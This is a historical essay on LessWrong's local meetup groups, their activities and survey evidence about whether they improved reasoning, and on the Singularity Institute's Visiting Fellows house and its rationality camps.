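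Sotala took much of the advice on starting and keeping a group from readers of the draft. One warned against formality in the early months, such as assigning roles or stopping off-topic conversations, and Sotala added a paragraph saying so. The guide also told organizers that any LessWrong readers who wanted to come had probably done so already. To attract other people, it recommended publishing accounts of meetups that had been fun, and improving the meetups first if the accounts didn't sound like fun. It also advised organizers to describe the group honestly, because people who come for self-improvement will leave if they find a philosophy club.

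The guide was weakest on very small groups. Its six roles would have been little use to a group of four. When a reader of the draft asked how to build momentum with only a few committed members, Sotala called it an excellent suggestion and asked whether anyone had ideas. Most of the replies were about finding more people through fliers, student societies and friends. The guide's advice came from the experience of people whose groups had survived. When one reader asked whether anyone had tested how meetups affected people's happiness or rationality, the best answer was that reader surveys came closest.

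Another reader of the finished guide found that some people could not announce a meetup on LessWrong at all, because the site hid the button from anyone who had not earned a couple of points from other readers' votes. Sotala and his helpers did not know this because they had all been on the site too long. People who had read LessWrong for years without commenting had to ask for votes before they could announce a meetup, as would-be organizers in Houston and Dorset did.

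### How many cities?

The weekly round-ups give a rough count of the places with meetups. In June 2011, *Upcoming meet-ups* listed 9 places with regular meetups, all in the United States or Canada. It also gave dates for irregular ones in 8 other places, including Bangalore, Edinburgh and Paris. In May 2012, Adamek listed 19 places with regular meetups, including London, Oxford and Melbourne. A year later, *Weekly LW Meetups* (2013) listed 16, with irregular meetups planned in 10 more places.

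| | June 2011 | May 2012 | May 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places with regular meetups | 9 | 19 | 16 |

The number of places with regular meetups doubled in a year and then stopped growing, even though organizers had the guide by then. Seven of the original nine were still on the list in 2013. San Francisco had dropped off it by May 2012, although Green-Lowe had hoped to continue the meetups there "until the Singularity". Berkeley and Mountain View remained on the list.

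These counts reflect what organizers reported. Adamek had to ask readers to tell him when a group on his list had stopped meeting. London was missing in June 2011, although readers had been meeting in a pub there the previous winter. It was missing again in May 2013 and back by August, according to that month's *Weekly LW Meetups* (2013). Vienna counted as a regular meetup location in May 2013, when it was about to hold its third meetup.

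### Keeping a small group alive

Many groups found it harder to hold a second meetup than a first. Alexey Morgunov had helped run the group in Cambridge, England, which began as a circle of friends and grew quickly once they thought to announce it on LessWrong. In March 2012, before a three-day visit to his family in Budapest, he announced a meetup there as an experiment. He expected three or four friends and up to three strangers, but fourteen people came and talked for almost four hours (Morgunov 2012, *Setting up LW meetups in unlikely places*).

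Two of the 14 had come by train from Bratislava, Slovakia. The meetup was on a Sunday evening, so they missed the last convenient train home and had to stay overnight. One of them described standing outside a café with two floors and dozens of tables, too shy to question strangers, until he noticed a sign. He wished he had known in advance to look for it. Sotala added that to the guide too, along with a section on founding groups while traveling.

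Only four people came to Budapest's next meetup, and a fifth joined later. They enjoyed it, and Morgunov thought four to seven people was the best size for a conversation. The earlier large turnout was probably due partly to his being a visitor. The guide recommends that travelers mention they are only in town briefly, because people are more likely to come if they won't get another chance. A local organizer can't do that every week. Readers in Norwich, England, and Graz, Austria, nevertheless followed Morgunov's example.

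Vancouver's group struggled for longer. Michael Keenan founded it in 2011 and later moved away. Evan Gaensbauer, one of his successors, wrote a history of the group for its other members in October 2014. In that history, *Excessive Navel Gazing*, Gaensbauer (2014) estimates from memory that a normal meetup drew 4 people in 2012 and a big one drew 8, and that a normal one drew 6 to 8 by 2014. He became a regular only in late 2012, but he had little reason to understate the early group's size. Members used to sit in a bagel shop and ask why they weren't as awesome as the people in New York or the Bay Area, and the best answer they could think of was that they were bad at it.

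For at least 18 months between 2012 and 2014, Wolf Tivy may have been the only person trying to keep the group going. Gaensbauer had sometimes felt that he was the only one trying, and wrote that it is tiring to organize something mainly for other people when you seem to be the only one who cares about it. New York also depended on one organizer at first, but when Murray left, Ryan was ready to take over.

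Distance made it harder to meet in Vancouver, where members lived all over the region and the bagel shop suited only those near the University of British Columbia. Gaensbauer suggested that anyone with nothing to do on a Sunday should go there at three in the afternoon, whether or not anybody had announced a meetup. He estimated the chance of finding another rationalist there at one in three or a little better.

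Of the 74 people on Vancouver's mailing list, 19 had been to a meetup in the past year. None of the organizers could remember when a notice on LessWrong had last brought in someone who hadn't already heard of the group. New York's group had also grown mostly through friends. The site seems to have worked well for starting groups, but after that each group's members had to find new people themselves.

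Some groups also met less often because members were busy or away. Vancouver held fewer meetups when they clashed with swing dancing, a skeptics' pub night or events run by local effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good). In 2014 several members were spending their evenings with a transhumanist group that had a better venue. In St. Louis nearly all the members were students, and the group stopped for the summer of 2011 because all but one of them lived elsewhere.

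Small groups could be pleasant, but they did not always last. In Marin County, north of San Francisco, about six people met for dinner at a member's house every Tuesday, according to *Weekly Marin CA Meetup*. That was within Morgunov's ideal range and close to the size that Sloan missed. In August 2012, a member in Salt Lake City wrote in *Next Meetup (Aug 18th)* that she most wanted the group to be "a tribe that reinforces the things you value". The site's old directory, LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong meetups (deprecated)*, later recorded that Marin had not met in a while and that Salt Lake City had been inactive since 2015. It also described Portland as lacking leadership and Brussels as "dead".

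Other groups continued or restarted under another name. Atlanta's group lapsed, and a new one formed there for readers of Slate Star Codex, the blog Scott Alexander began in 2013. *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026), posted on its successor, Astral Codex Ten, announced meetups in more than 180 cities.

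## What did people do at meetups, and did it improve their thinking?

Notices on LessWrong gave the location of a meetup and sometimes its topic, but seldom described what happened there. The group in Washington, DC, kept better records. In *Proposal*, Lin (2012) suggested writing down each week who had come and what they had done. Other members liked the idea but objected to listing names, because anyone on the internet could read their mailing list. One thought it unkind to publish people's movements. Another suggested showing attendance with colored blocks that would move away from a line as people stopped coming. Lin ended up recording the number of attendees instead of their names.

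On January 13, 2013, 7 people came, as far as he could remember. Another week later 5 came, and the week after, 4. Attendance averaged about 6 until the end of March, and between 10 and 11 in July and August.

### A calibration exercise

The group spent the January 13 meetup on calibration. People are well calibrated if they are right about as often as they expect to be, so that about 70% of the things they are 70% sure of turn out to be true. The members estimated the size and mass of several objects, the volume of some containers and the nutritional content of at least two foods. They seemed much better at size than at mass, and Lin thought differences in density might have thrown them off. He did not record whether anyone had said how sure they were. If nobody did, the exercise tested only accuracy, because someone who guesses badly can still be well calibrated if they know how badly they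 guess.

A group that wants to test calibration needs a kitchen scale and about ten household objects. Before anyone weighs them, each person writes down a range for each object, wide enough that they are 80% sure it contains the true weight. The group then weighs everything. About eight of a well-calibrated person's ten ranges should contain the true weight. People who get only four or five right are probably overconfident and should use wider ranges next time.

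True-or-false questions need a different method. Each person answers and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%. One common way to score the answers is the Brier score, in which a lower number is better. A right answer scores the square of 1 minus the confidence, a wrong answer scores the square of the confidence, and the Brier score is the average. Suppose someone answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets six right. The right answers score 0.01 each and the wrong ones 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33. With 60% confidence, the average would have been 0.24. Even 50% confidence on every question, which amounts to guessing, would have given a better score of 0.25.

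Ten questions are too few to measure calibration reliably, because even a perfectly calibrated person who gives ten 80% ranges will have six or fewer contain the right answer about one time in eight. A group would have to repeat the exercise and keep the scores to find out whether anyone was improving. The Washington log mentions only one such session between January and August.

### Goals, talks and games

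On January 27 the Washington members planned to infer one another's real goals from what they had achieved in 2012, as an alternative to New Year's resolutions. They ended up talking about careers, science and "a certain piece of glass". They tried again at the end of August, with 12 people and a shared spreadsheet for short-term goals. Some didn't want to put their goals on it, so the group split up for a while.

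The New York group's practice of setting weekly goals and reporting on them at the next meetup seems easier to copy. Each person names one thing to finish within the week, somebody writes it down, and the group starts the next meetup by going through the list. New Yorkers could also post their goals to the group's mailing list, where people who had missed the meetup would see them.

Several groups studied the Sequences together. In New York, Andrew Rettek gave a public talk covering the first part, and the Mountain View group set aside half an hour for study before its Thursday meetup. Speakers could not assume that everyone had done the reading, since about a quarter of respondents to Alexander's 2012 survey had read nearly all of the Sequences and 8% had never heard of them. A member who knows an essay well can explain its argument and then ask the others for examples from their own lives,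 which gives newcomers something to say.

In Washington, members mostly gave talks on subjects they already knew. One explained supply and demand, and another taught Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on formal logic. The group put off a talk on stress and strain because only 4 people had come. Robin Hanson visited in September and spent about half the time on prediction markets. The group also held a book exchange in April, where all 7 people gave and received at least one book, and a discussion of "life hacks" in May, which was mostly about food, including cooking.

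About two-thirds of the log's entries include some kind of game. Zendo was the most like an exercise in reasoning. One player invents a secret rule about arrangements of small pieces, and the others build arrangements to discover it. Players who build only examples that should fit their favorite theory often get stuck, because a test that could prove the theory wrong is usually more informative. The group also tried "biased" versions of games, in which players act out a cognitive bias. This worked with Pandemic, a board game about stopping diseases, but not so well with Zendo. On other evenings, members took turns listing the properties of a pepper shaker or played a role-playing game set in small-town Colorado.

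Judging from the log, the group seems to have been a circle of friends who liked games and talk and occasionally practiced reasoning, which may be why it grew. On July 28 one member brought four friends, who fitted in well, and in August a notice on an online Lojban forum attracted another speaker of the language.

### The winter solstice

New York's best-known activity was more solemn. In December 2011, about 20 members met for dinner and an evening of songs, stories and recitations that Raymond Arnold had put together to mark the winter solstice. They celebrated ancient astronomers and the work people had done over the past 5,000 years to make winter less dangerous. Arnold recalled in *Solstice 2014* (2014) that they put out candles one by one as they acknowledged increasingly harsh facts, until they sat in complete darkness. The program then turned to what people had achieved and could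 still do for one another.

Arnold also admitted in *Designing Ritual* that he had long wanted a "Cthulhu-caroling party", named after the monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. He advised others to build on ideas their group already shared, because people feel on edge in unfamiliar situations and one purpose of tradition is to comfort them.

*Meetup : Winter Solstice Megameetup* invited people from other states to New York for the next year's event, held over the weekend of December 15 and 16, 2012, probably with music on Saturday evening and free discussion on Sunday. Some people from outside the LessWrong community came and told Arnold they had found it very moving. For 2013 he planned a concert, and in *Winter Solstice 2013 Kickstarter the Big One* (2013) he asked for money to rent the 800-seat auditorium of the New York Society for Ethical Culture, which he hoped to fill. People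 who wanted to attend could pledge through the fundraising page, which in effect turned a gathering of friends into a ticketed event.

On the Secular Solstice website, Arnold described a New York celebration that he had spent a year planning and that drew 150 people in awful weather. This was probably the 2013 concert. If so, it fell far short of 800 people but drew more than seven times as many as the first one. Religion News Service reported in 2014 that the previous year's event had been packed, and that Seattle, San Diego and Leipzig would now hold their own. It called the 2013 event the first, presumably because the earlier two had been much less public. New York still held a solstice in 2024, with sleeping space for visitors over three nights, according to *Registrations Open for 2024 NYC Secular Solstice* (2024).

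Arnold argued for ritual in several posts after the first celebration. His first and simplest reason was that singing and telling stories with friends is fun, and that atheists had been going without it. He also thought ritual could help people leave a religion, since they would not have to give up everything they had enjoyed about it.

His more ambitious argument was about motivation. Studying rationality had made him better at recognizing what would do the most good, but it had not made him care more. He still felt less for a million starving strangers than for one smiling orphan he could hand a Christmas present to, and people in the distant future seemed even less real. Planning the solstice around the past, present and future had finally helped him feel the importance of existential risk. He had not decided to support the Singularity Institute, but he thought he could now act if he saw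 good evidence that it was effective.

Arnold took seriously the danger that a ritual could strengthen a false belief as easily as a true one. He was uneasy about how good it had felt to sing "Singularity", a song about a wonderful technological future, in a group. One guest told him it was like worshipping the Singularity. He kept the song, arguing that a few evenings of singing a year would influence people much less than their constant talk about the Singularity. He wanted the group to review its traditions and drop those that no longer seemed true.

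Many LessWrong readers disliked the idea of designing rituals. One cringed at earnest rationalists inventing them, though this reader thought the reaction might be British, and suspected that the community was drifting from its purpose. The same reader wanted to discuss interesting ideas, feared that people who came to think of themselves as LessWrongers would get too attached to the site's beliefs, and asked why they couldn't just have a party. Another felt a strong "ick" at the thought of anyone designing a ritual on purpose.

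Others proposed safeguards, including a set of rules under which nobody would have to say or sing anything they thought untrue, and people could easily refuse alcohol without drawing attention. Someone suggested that if they were ever sacrificing virgins, they had probably gone wrong. Another commenter worried that people with a list of forbidden acts would decide to sacrifice grandmothers instead. One defender pointed out that a group can hold a monthly singing night without becoming a choir, and someone who had been to a solstice said they felt comfortable not singing some of the time.

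The fear of growing too attached to the site's beliefs applies to close groups in general. Friendships and weekly meetups probably bind people to a group's beliefs more strongly than one evening of songs. Arnold's claim about motivation rests on his own experience. His feelings changed only after several weeks of intense preparation, and he doubted that the first celebration had changed his guests' feelings.

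### The test of overconfidence

Alexander's 2012 survey included a calibration question. He asked readers to guess the year Thomas Bayes, of Bayes' theorem, was born, and to say how confident they were of being within 20 years. He took 1701 as the correct year.

| Stated confidence | People | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15% | 183 | 14.8% |
| 25–35% | 225 | 10.7% |
| 45–55% | 118 | 17% |
| 65–75% | 34 | 26.4% |
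| 85–95% | 20 | 60.2% |
| 95–100% | 23 | 85.7% |

People who were about 50% sure were right only 17% of the time. Alexander called the results atrocious. He hoped that newcomers had lowered the average, so he looked separately at about 210 people who had been on the site for at least two years and had earned at least 100 points from other readers' votes. They did no better. He asked what the community was doing if it had not learned to avoid the one bias it could measure really well.

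However, one question is a poor test. Half of the readers guessed 1780 or later, and many may have made the same mistake because, as Alexander pointed out, Bayesian statistics seems modern. Even people who are generally well calibrated will look overconfident on a question that misleads nearly everyone. The previous year's results had been encouraging. Still, the experienced users had no obvious excuse for being so sure, and there is no evidence in the answers that years on the site had taught them to be more careful.

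### Five questions about bias

CFAR, the workshop nonprofit, added five questions to the same survey. One of its staff compared the third of respondents who were most involved in the community with the third who were least involved. The measure of involvement combined site use, points from votes, time in the community, how much of the Sequences someone had read, and whether they had been to a meetup.

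In the first question, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people think they need to know whether Anne is married. If she is, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her.

In the second question, respondents chose between $55 now and $75 in 60 days. In the third, they judged whether a small or a large hospital would have more days on which over 60% of the babies born were girls. The small one would, because small samples vary more. In the fourth, they chose among three migraine drugs, one of which was included only to make another look better.

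| Less biased answer | Earlier study | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married people | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| $75 later | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Small hospital | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Migraine drugs | no figure | 44% | 57% |

The fifth question tested anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. Respondents generated a random number and then guessed the height of the tallest redwood. Among Americans, guesses rose by about 14 feet for every 100-foot increase in the random number, a smaller effect than in earlier experiments. The most involved third did no better than the least involved.

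The differences on the first, third and fourth questions were substantial and remained almost as large after the analyst controlled for intelligence test scores. But meetup attendance was only one of five components, and it had the weakest correlation with unbiased answers. The correlation was 0.18, so attendance accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores.

Commenters offered several other explanations. One suspected that the more involved readers had put more effort into the survey. Someone checked this by counting skipped questions. People who got the first question right had skipped about one fewer than those who got it wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Another reader thought LessWrong had already discussed the puzzle about Anne, in which case some people would have remembered the answer. A third doubted that the test measured anything important, because they had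 met some impressively rational people through the site and about as many who reasoned terribly about their own lives but would probably do well on such questions.

The commenter's objection may also help explain why more experienced people answered the puzzles better but were not better calibrated. Readers can learn from an essay that this kind of puzzle has a trick in it, but to become well calibrated they need to make many predictions and see the results.

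### Why the comparison cannot settle it

People chose whether to attend meetups and whether to keep going, so regular attendees may have been better at reasoning questions before their first meetup. In a hypothetical group of 100 readers, half are good reasoners, and 60% of the good reasoners go to meetups but only 30% of the others do. Two-thirds of the attendees will then be good reasoners, compared with 36% of those who stay at home, even if nobody learns anything at the meetups.

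The CFAR analyst acknowledged that the site might attract unusually rational people or just make its readers familiar with the standard tests. A better study would have tested newcomers at their first meetup and again a year later, along with similar readers who had no group nearby.

In the 2013 survey, 35% of regular meetup-goers said their lives were much better than they would have been without the community, compared with 15% of all respondents. The share was 50% among people who saw other members all the time and 61% among those who had found a romantic partner through LessWrong. After adjustment for other kinds of involvement, the link with meetups was weaker and could have been chance (p = 0.07). These results come from *Practical Benefits of Rationality (LW Census Results)*, by a CFAR staff member who posted as Unnamed (2014).

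The survey also asked how often respondents found a new technique that helped them, since happier people are not necessarily better reasoners. The average was once every 146 days, and regular meetup-goers were not meaningfully different, at once every 151 days after the same adjustment. Close friends of other members and people who had attended a CFAR workshop reported finding techniques more often, apparently because they tried more of them. Unnamed worked for CFAR but warned that people who like trying things may also be more likely to sign up for a workshop or move near other rationalists.

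A commenter raised a problem that affects all the surveys. Someone who thought LessWrong had made their life much worse would probably have left, and so would not have answered.

### What members said

In *Reflections on rationality a year out*, a member who posted as SarahC wrote that in a year she had met other rationalists in person, changed her diet, started cognitive behavioral therapy and published popular science articles under her own name. She posted her weekly goals to the New York mailing list and was aiming to work 60 hours a week, after a period when she had often managed only 5 hours on a weekday.

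Some of the changes she described were in her reasoning. She had become better at predicting how well she had done on her schoolwork. When someone first told her that a good statistician could make a lot of money in car insurance, she dismissed it as low status. About five months later she heard the same suggestion and thought it was a decent idea.

A reader replied that the benefit might come from the company rather than the beliefs, as with churchgoers, and that rationality was not the most likely explanation. SarahC might have picked up her new friends' habits and come to see herself as they saw her. The reader still credited the Sequences with bringing together people who would never have fitted into a church.

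Another commenter had spent two years in a church in Waco, Texas, hoping for the social benefits, and had been happier during one month with the New York group. This suggests that a friendly community isn't enough for everyone, but he didn't share the church's beliefs, so it's not surprising that he felt more at home among rationalists. He could have been happier there even if the group hadn't improved his reasoning.

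SarahC accepted part of the argument, writing that some of the change came from belonging to a community and some from knowing people who weren't students or academics. But she maintained that she was also estimating probabilities better and paying more attention to evidence. Her grades could have shown whether her estimates had improved, but she gave no figures.

Alexander had been more skeptical in 2009, when he wrote that Overcoming Bias had given him countless benefits in clarity of mind but almost no practical ones he could think of. Many years later a reader told him he had been wrong, because the blog had helped him write two successful blogs of his own. Those may well owe a lot to the community, but they are evidence about only one person, an unusually gifted writer.

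### What were meetups for?

In 2018 an organizer interviewed people from eight groups around the world and collected anecdotes from dozens more. The organizer had started a group the year before and soon realized that it had no purpose beyond existing. Nobody seemed to have explained what meetups should accomplish or looked systematically at what they had accomplished.

The people interviewed said their groups introduced newcomers to rationality and effective altruism, kept existing members interested and gave them friends. Groups also sent people to CFAR workshops and encouraged some to move to the Bay Area. The organizer valued this because some of those people might help reduce existential risk, but admitted it was unclear how often any of it happened. Someone might quit a dull job and move across the country after one or two meetups, while others were content to stay in their local group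 for years.

Members of all the lasting groups spent time together outside the official meetups. Seattle's reading group went to dinner after every session. The organizer advised groups to alternate planned sessions with purely social ones, since planned sessions alone would produce few friendships and a purely social group would probably not accomplish much. The organizer also recommended a moderator to keep discussions on topic, which might have helped at one Washington meetup.

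## What happened in the Singularity Institute's house?

Some meetup organizers hoped their members would move to the Bay Area and work on existential risk. The Singularity Institute pursued this more directly by giving people somewhere to live. In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong readers gathered in a big house in Santa Clara, at the southern end of San Francisco Bay, to work on the institute's projects. They were its first Visiting Fellows, and the program continued until March 2011.

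### An open invitation

That December the institute began to accept people all year round. Anna Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, asked for applicants who got things done, aspired to rationality and were passionate about reducing existential risk. She said almost any other skill might help, including law, web design and management, as might an interest in forming strong communities. Salamon was on the institute's staff and was writing to recruit people, but she was also enthusiastic, and said that working with the first group had felt like learning to think.

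The institute paid for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but offered no other stipend. By May 2010, people could stay from a week to three months.

Fellows could work on theoretical projects in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, or anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything. Salamon called these "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". Others would write academic papers on questions such as how fast a very capable AI might emerge, make videos, plan a popular book or improve LessWrong's wiki. Fellows could also edit The Uncertain Future, a website that turned visitors' estimates into a forecast.

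Salamon knew of more than one brilliant person who had never contacted the institute because they feared they weren't good enough. She asked such people to apply anyway and let the institute say no. In the comments on *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, several readers blamed this fear on an old document by Yudkowsky, which warned that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough to build friendly AI. One reader had concluded that the institute only had use for programmers and donors. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing the final programming team, and that Salamon could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

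Nineteen people soon emailed her. Instead of rejecting applicants, the institute often didn't reply. One applicant wrote on January 10, heard nothing, and asked in the comments whether the email had arrived. Another learned of their rejection only after several months and some pestering. Salamon apologized for this in 2011.

### How Mike Blume came to stay

Mike Blume was studying for a doctorate in experimental particle physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Kaj Sotala, who later wrote the guide for meetup organizers, was himself a fellow in spring 2010. *Travel diary, days 38-47*, which Sotala published as xuenay, includes an interview in which Blume explained how he ended up in the house.

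A roommate had recommended the web comic XKCD, which led Blume to the link-sharing site Reddit, where people were posting Yudkowsky's essays. He found them very uncomfortable to read. He was still a Christian, and had stopped thinking about the arguments against his faith in the hope that a better argument for it would turn up. The essays on self-deception persuaded him that he already knew the answer. He began posting on LessWrong, asking questions such as how to raise rationalist children, and became one of its more highly ranked authors.

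In 2009 Salamon proposed a meetup in Santa Barbara while passing through. The next day she talked with Blume about existential risk. She argued that with billions of lives at stake, even a one in a thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions of people for certain. Blume asked the physics office for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara for the summer. He was still there a year later, and no longer thought of himself as a doctoral student.

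Salamon's argument multiplies the number of people alive by the chance of saving them. There were nearly 7 billion people in 2009, so a one in a thousand chance of saving them all is worth about 7 million lives on average. At one in a million it is worth 7,000, and at one in a billion it is worth 7. The conclusion can therefore hold even if the odds are very low. But nobody knew which of these odds applied to a physics student who left his course, and the argument gives no way to find out.

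Blume first helped two other fellows with a paper that involved some economics and mathematical modeling. He enjoyed it but decided others were much more productive at writing papers. He liked computers, so he became the house's technical support. He set up a private copy of LessWrong where residents could discuss their projects, and a network connection for people working elsewhere. When the remaining work was mostly maintenance, he began handing it over to another resident, Louie Helm.

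By the time of the interview, Blume had concluded that the institute could always use money. He was learning web programming in the sunroom with Rolf Nelson, who was building a site to collect the most persuasive reviews for and against popular science books. Blume hoped this would lead to a steady software job, with a salary that he thought would pay for food and housing for two or three full-time interns. He had given up physics a year earlier to help reduce existential risk directly, and he now planned to support other people doing that work.

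### Daily life

Blume preferred the house to living alone. People sometimes left a mess or didn't wash the dishes, but they had interesting conversations at all hours, and he liked being able to put some food in a pot and feed ten people. When he arrived, the house had one car, a stick shift that only Salamon could drive. He got his license at 24 so he could help.

Michael Vassar, the institute's president, compared the house to a university, and Blume agreed. He thought its main purpose was to make people more capable and more aware of how hard the problem was, and to start a community that would keep working on it. The teaching was very informal. Fellows could do more or less whatever they wanted, which Sotala said he and some others had found difficult at first, though he had come to prefer it.

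The residents had recently started a points system. They still chose their own projects, but the points gave them a rough idea of which would be most valuable. Blume thought it was "pretty nifty", although he hadn't used it himself. Neither he nor Sotala explained in the interview who decided what a project was worth. That would have mattered a lot, because nobody could be sure what reduced existential risk.

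A fellow who stayed for a month in the summer of 2010 described the institute as a "startup think-tank" where he did whatever needed doing that day. He taught someone to program in C, proofread others' writing, and helped with a grant application and preparations for the Singularity Summit. He also drafted a paper arguing that capable AIs would face a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. He enjoyed his stay, and his only complaint was about the sourdough bread.

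Yudkowsky did not run the program, and one visitor doubted that he had noticed the visit. But he once came to the house for help. He was trying to turn the Sequences into a book and was writing very slowly without the comments his blog posts used to get. He wondered whether he would do better with somebody watching. A few days later, with Sotala just sitting beside him, he beat his record for words written in a day, and he asked Sotala to keep coming. This is one of the clearer cases of a fellow making a difference to the institute's work.

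The house was also open to outsiders. *Bay Area Meetup Saturday 6/12* (2010) invited readers to the house on Benton Street to meet the new fellows. One reader asked whether he could send his robot instead, if someone picked it up from the airport, and was told to get in touch. The program left Benton Street at the end of November 2010 and was soon in temporary quarters before a move to Berkeley. When a reader who hoped to visit in January asked for the new address in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, the first reply jokingly accused the reader of being an unfriendly AI.

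### What became of the fellows

In 2009, a Swedish software developer used his vacation to stay in the house for five weeks. He worked on the Singularity Summit's website and The Uncertain Future, read many papers and talked about "weird forms of decision theories". He went back that autumn, mainly to look for work in the Bay Area. He seemed to have found a programming job, and he planned to donate part of his pay and work on the institute's projects. He most regretted reading the site for so long before getting in touch.

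Others stayed closer to the institute. Another member of the 2009 group returned as a volunteer and was helping to write academic papers. Sotala's meetup guide also began with a request from the institute. A visitor who compared his two-week stay to a two-week LessWrong meetup said he was now "in the network". He intended to succeed in a field he enjoyed and give some of the money to reducing existential risk.

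These people were all still in contact with the community when they wrote, and several were answering questions from possible applicants. Their accounts contain little about fellows who went home and lost interest. A reader who knew several fellows believed most had been students or unemployed. The reader's friend, who had met only fellows from outside the summer groups, thought they did not seem very practical or interested in results. This is secondhand, but free housing without a salary would tend to attract people who had no job to leave.

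### What it cost

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, interviewed members of the institute's staff, including Jasen Murray, who had left the New York group to run the program. Karnofsky was considering what to tell people who already gave to the institute, so the staff had a reason to present the program well. They also corrected and commented on his notes before he published them.

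They estimated that the program cost about $15,000 a month, which would be $180,000 over a full year, more than a third of the institute's expenses of around $500,000. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, Vassar $60,000 and Salamon $36,000. The notes are inconsistent about what fellows received. According to one sentence, all of them got $1,500 a month as well as room and board, but according to another, only Murray and two others got the money. The second version fits the terms Salamon had advertised.

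The staff regarded the program mostly as a way to spend a few months with interesting people, and thought it had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". The institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel, a technology investor. If the staff meant a whole year of the program, at $15,000 a month, the fellows would have had to account for at least 40% of the rest. They may have done so, since one rich recruit would be enough, but the staff gave no list of donations, and some of the donors might have given anyway.

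Karnofsky accepted more of the institute's case than most outsiders did. He agreed that unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence and that friendly AI, if it came first, would be enormously good. But he doubted that the institute had the right people or the right approach. He argued that if its people had rare insight, they ought to be able to turn it into something others would recognize as impressive, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy. He also thought that trying would give them a standard other than their own intuitions.

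The staff said they were trying to publish more, and admitted that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had abandoned a programming language that might have become well known. They named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, as impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas without finding one. The staff were less willing to produce commercial technology, because anything useful for building AI in general might also help someone build unfriendly AI. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, but did not convince them.

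Some people had told Karnofsky that the project was worth supporting even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands your money and promises an enormous reward that will almost certainly never come. The staff agreed with him and said they did not use the argument. Salamon had asked Blume to consider odds of one in a thousand, which are not infinitesimal, but Karnofsky's objection still applies to anyone who cannot say why the odds are that good. He wanted evidence that the work could succeed before he multiplied its chance of success by a payoff in the billions.

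He doubted the institute as a whole. Fellows at the time were trying to model "friendliness" mathematically and thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens, and this work was unlikely to produce a patent.

### Ten weeks of boot camp

Murray told Karnofsky that the fellowships would end that March and that a more structured program would follow. *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) invited readers to spend ten weeks, from early June to mid-August, learning "mental skills". Six days a week, participants would meditate, cook, attend lectures, do exercises and work out together. They would learn to draw, both to notice details and to discover that they could do things that had seemed impossible. They would practice "rejection therapy", making requests they expected people to refuse. Some would finish at Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. The institute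 again covered room, board and airfare.

Many readers were delighted, but few people with jobs or families could go. One reader with a full-time engineering job thought the program suited only students, the unemployed and people with extremely flexible work. Another calculated that six 11-hour days a week for ten weeks came to 660 hours, compared with about 42 hours of class in a college course, and recommended trying something shorter first. A third asked whether participants, who would live with their teachers and one another all summer, could refuse particular exercises.

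The organizers had promised to run A/B tests, trying different exercises on different participants to see which worked best. That would have been difficult with a group of about ten. Suppose four out of five people improve after one exercise and two out of five after another. Even if the choice of exercise made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in favor of the first about one time in four.

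One participant began a blog. *The first four days* (2011) describes an hour-long talk on meditation, followed by practice at noticing breaths, physical sensations, thoughts and emotions. For rejection therapy, the blogger asked several people to swap T-shirts and asked at least three ice cream shops for free ice cream. The blogger found this fun, though it didn't seem useful. Other participants asked strangers in Berkeley for money, which the blogger disliked because they wouldn't want to be asked for money themselves.

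In Salamon's "updating game", everyone privately guessed the answer to an obscure trivia question, such as the year a woman first orbited the Earth. They shared their guesses and reasons, then guessed again. The aim was to feel what it is like to change one's mind by the right amount. The diarist seemed to change too little and others too much. The program was supposed to measure what worked, but the players did not keep proper records of the game, so nobody could check these impressions.

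Luke Muehlhauser taught body language and had participants stare into each other's eyes for 15 minutes. The diarist looked away five times and remained unsure why anyone would need this skill. Muehlhauser later explained that being comfortable with eye contact helps when listening to people or talking to high-status people.

The most useful exercise was giving reasons for a belief instead of justifications. A reason is whatever caused someone to hold the belief, and a justification is an argument they could make for it afterwards. The diarist believed the blog was in Arial because the letters looked like ones other people had called Arial, and because of a memory of clicking a button to change the font. They presumably started with fonts because it is much harder to be this honest about politics or religion.

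By the end of the first week, the diarist expected to benefit from living with "10 other bright, interesting people" but had doubts about the lessons. Salamon replied in the comments, suggesting that participants try the exercises wholeheartedly and judge them afterwards, because people who worry about looking silly find it harder to change how they think. She wrote that rationality was in some ways easier to learn than to teach, and that if the camp worked, it would be because participants shaped it themselves. Her advice is good for a student, but it makes the teaching hard to evaluate, since an organizer could blame any failure on a participant not trying hard enough.

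### The shorter camp

The institute had the boot camp's building in Berkeley for a week before the program began, and ran a free "mini-camp" there from May 28 to June 4. The camp received 112 applications for just over 20 places. Participants had two three-hour sessions a day, half of them on rationality and the rest on social skills and existential risk. In the evenings they could sing karaoke or play poker.

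At the end of the camp, the participants filled in an anonymous survey. The institute published the answers in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), which advertised three more camps, now at $650 for three days or $1,500 for eight.

| Question (answered from 0 to 10) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Did you like spending time with the other participants? | 9 | 8.8 |
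| Are you more motivated to modify your emotions and dispositions? | 9 | 8.3 |
| Have you become more skilled at doing so? | 7 | 6.3 |
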